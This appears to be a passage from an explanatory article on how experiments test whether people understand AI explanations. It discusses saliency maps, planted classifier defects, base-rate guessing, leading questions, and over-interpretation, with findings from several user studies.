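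The maps had a large effect on which features people named. Features that a map can mark, such as ears or legs, made up 83.9% of those named by people with maps and 54.6% of those named by people without them. But people with maps predicted only 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without maps. The researchers had no answer key for the features, so these results don't show that people named the right ones and still couldn't predict the outputs. The maps may have drawn attention to ears whether or not ears determined the output.

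People could also have scored well at prediction without understanding the network. It reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, wrongly in four of them, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%, well above the average with maps. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem in the fox task, where the network gave each of its two answers equally often.

People can also predict a model's output well and still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output than those who couldn't, but no better at noticing its sizable mistakes. To notice a mistake, they needed to know about apartments as well as about the model.

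*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues more generally that being able to reproduce a process doesn't necessarily mean understanding it. So it is best to use both a prediction test and the defect test, since each can fail a person whom the other would pass by mistake.

### People may guess a familiar cue

Anyone who has heard that image classifiers rely on backgrounds can suggest snow without learning anything from an explanation. How much a correct answer is worth depends on how often people would give it anyway. If people who understand the defect name it with probability $p$, and people who don't understand it name it with probability $g$, then

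$$\text{odds after a correct answer}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{p}{g}$$

After a wrong answer, the multiplier is $(1-p)/(1-g)$. Suppose the odds of understanding start even, $p$ is 95%, and $g$ is 45%, close to the share of Ribeiro's students who named snow before seeing explanations. A correct answer then raises the probability of understanding only to 68%, but a wrong answer lowers it to 8%. For an obscure cue that 60% of those who understand and 5% of those who don't would name, a correct answer raises the probability to 92%, and a wrong one lowers it only to 30%. Passing is therefore stronger evidence when the cue is obscure than when it is obvious, and failing is weaker evidence.

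Experimenters can measure $g$ by asking a separate group to guess the defect from a description of the task alone. They can also use an unfamiliar domain, such as the abstract animals, where people have no prior expectations about what the defect might be. But an unfamiliar domain also removes knowledge that a real user would need. A doctor knows that a hospital tag has nothing to do with bone development, while nobody can know whether an abstract animal's colour should matter. An unfamiliar domain is therefore good for testing whether people can find a cue, but not whether they recognise it as a fault.

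### The question may make people suspicious

If an experimenter asks "What is wrong with this classifier?", participants will assume that something is. They may look harder than a real user would, or report the first odd thing they see. In Adebayo's study, for example, participants who had been warned tended to be stricter with sound models too.

Suspicion alone doesn't help participants distinguish a defective model from a sound one, so the main control is to give half the participants a sound model and ask them the same question. If 70% report snow for the defective model and 60% for the sound one, most of the reports have nothing to do with the defect. If the figures are 70% and 5%, indiscriminate suspicion can't explain the result.

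This control doesn't show whether people would have looked for a defect without being asked. To test this, experimenters could ask some participants, chosen at random, a neutral question such as "How does this classifier decide?" A person who names the defect only when asked the leading question may understand the explanation well, but she might not notice the same defect in practice.

### A planted defect may be too easy

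Alqaraawi and colleagues call the husky and wolf classifier a very simple scenario with an obvious bias, and doubt that the result applies to more complex networks. A real defect may affect only some predictions, or depend on a combination of features that no single word describes.

This is a good reason not to generalise from a pass, but a weaker reason to ignore a failure, because people who miss an obvious defect will probably miss a subtle one of the same kind. Easy planted defects therefore help rule out explanation methods that don't work, even if they can't show that a method is good enough to use in practice.

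Experimenters can test how far a success generalizes by planting the same cue at several strengths. If 80% of people find a hospital tag that changes nine predictions in ten, but only 20% find one that changes three in ten, success with the strong defect doesn't show that people can find weak ones. Experimenters should vary the cue's complexity separately, because a tag is easy to see and name even when its influence is weak. They could also compare these results with those for a defect that nobody planted but that researchers have confirmed by editing images.

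### One defect is a small part of a model

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) distinguishes understanding why a model made a single prediction from understanding the model as a whole, and suggests that the two may require different abilities. Naming a defect falls between them, because a defect affects many predictions but seldom all. Snow explains nearly everything the husky and wolf classifier does. But a person who knows that forks cause the network with 12 triggers to answer "cicada" still knows almost nothing about how it recognises its 1,000 classes.

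Calling this a failure of the test would be unfair if the experimenters claim only that people understood the defect. An engineer deciding whether to withdraw a network may need to know about only one serious fault. But it would be a mistake to report the result as "participants understood the model".

Experimenters who want to make the larger claim should have people predict outputs for inputs both with and without the cue, and report the two scores separately. Someone who scores 90% on pictures with forks and no better than chance on the others understands the fault but not the network, and averaging the two scores would hide this.

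### What can go wrong when people fail

A failure can have at least four causes, and each requires a different control:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation doesn't contain the cue | Replace it with a correct one made by hand | People find the defect with the handmade explanation |
| The display is confusing | Present the same explanation in another form | People do better with the same information |
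| Participants haven't learned to use explanations | Let them practise on a different defect, with feedback | People do better after practice |
| The defect is too weak or too hard to describe | Plant a stronger or simpler version | People find only the easier version |

Experimenters can also show participants a deliberately wrong explanation, such as maps that mark the animals' ears when the classifier relies on snow. If participants answer "ears", they have read the maps as intended and believed them, so poor reading is less likely to explain a failure with the original maps. If they answer "snow" as often as people with correct maps do, they probably aren't using the maps. The uninformative map in the prediction experiment can't show this, because it doesn't point to a particular wrong answer.

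Colin and colleagues tried to rule out the third cause in advance. Participants had to pass a practice session, a quiz on the instructions, and attention checks in which a training picture reappeared with its answer still available. These requirements make it less likely that confusion about the task caused the failure with the foxes. The results therefore apply to people who met them, and less careful users may do worse.

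### Concluding more than an explanation supports

People can also make mistakes when the explanation is correct. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, using two kinds of model simple enough for the researchers to guarantee accurate explanations. The models estimated whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. Most of the 200 participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

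Each participant saw four explanations: a chart of how important each feature was, a plot of how the prediction changed with two features, a counterfactual in words, and the model itself. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, the importance chart can show that glucose is the most important feature, but not whether raising someone's insulin would raise or lower the predicted risk.

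When the explanation was enough to tell whether a statement was true, 85% of people were right with the plot, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They did much worse when it wasn't enough and the correct answer was "cannot infer". With the counterfactual, 39% gave that answer, and the paper's regression implies roughly 20% to 27% for the other three explanations. With the importance chart and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

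Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are especially easy to over-interpret. This holds when the plot and the chart are compared with counterfactuals. But people understood the model itself least well, and they weren't significantly better at recognising its limits than the limits of the plot or the chart. The answer format may also have contributed. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for every open statement and only for those, so a person who dislikes admitting that she can't tell would produce the same pattern.

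The experiment still shows a risk for defect tests. A participant may correctly name insulin as a feature the model uses but make up the direction of its effect. A scoring rule that gives credit for the feature alone won't detect this.

### Generalisations and mistakes that look alike

In Müller (2025), *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, 33 people judged a simulated AI that classified scenes near railway tracks as dangerous or not. The AI's explanation for each decision was a set of five picture snippets. If the scene showed a man walking on the tracks, for example, the snippets might show one of the following:

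| Snippets | Average rating of the AI, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| People doing various things on the tracks (generalisation) | 54.8 |
| People standing on the tracks (wrong action) | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places (wrong relation to the tracks) | 39.9 |
| People who share only something like blue jeans (irrelevant) | 31.9 |

Müller had expected people to value the generalisation because it suggests that the AI ignores details irrelevant to danger. Instead, they rated it lower than the exact match and about the same as the consistently wrong action. They objected when the snippets ignored where people were in relation to the tracks.

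As with the constant backgrounds in Müller and Klausing's later study, participants may have noticed the wrong action but not minded it, because standing on the tracks is dangerous too. Participants' descriptions fit this reading, since they mentioned people's relation to the tracks far more often than people's actions. Asking participants to predict the AI's answer when only the action changes would test this directly.

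### Sound features that look like defects

Some features look wrong even though the model is right to use them. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained classifiers to label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. In reviews of car products, "fit" counted towards a negative review. This makes sense because customers complain when a part doesn't fit but seldom mention it when it does. Similarly, "problems" can count towards a positive review because satisfied customers write "no problems".

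The researchers tested 300 people on such words, in six groups of 50. Participants judged whether each word pointed to a positive or a negative review, described situations where reviewers would use it that way, and said whether the AI should treat it as strong evidence. One group had no help. The other five each saw one of the following: a pie chart of how often the word appeared in positive and negative reviews, example reviews, common phrases containing the word, the pie chart with the examples, or the pie chart with the phrases.

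Without help, people got the direction right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Only 25% of their answers both got the direction right and accepted the word as strong evidence. The pie chart significantly improved both results, but people who saw only the chart had difficulty describing valid situations and could not explain the directions they got right. Examples and phrases helped people explain the direction, and combining them with the chart gave the best judgements.

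Getting the direction right requires little more than reading the chart. People's difficulty with reasons is more informative, because it shows that they can have correct information about a feature and still find it puzzling.

In a defect test, these people might report "fit" as an irrelevant cue. This would be a false alarm, because removing any of the tested words made the classifier significantly less accurate. A sound model that uses only obvious features wouldn't reveal such false alarms, so experimenters should include some sound but surprising features. They should also be careful with persuasive written reasons. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment by Schuff and colleagues in which people made up reasons why randomly highlighted words were important.
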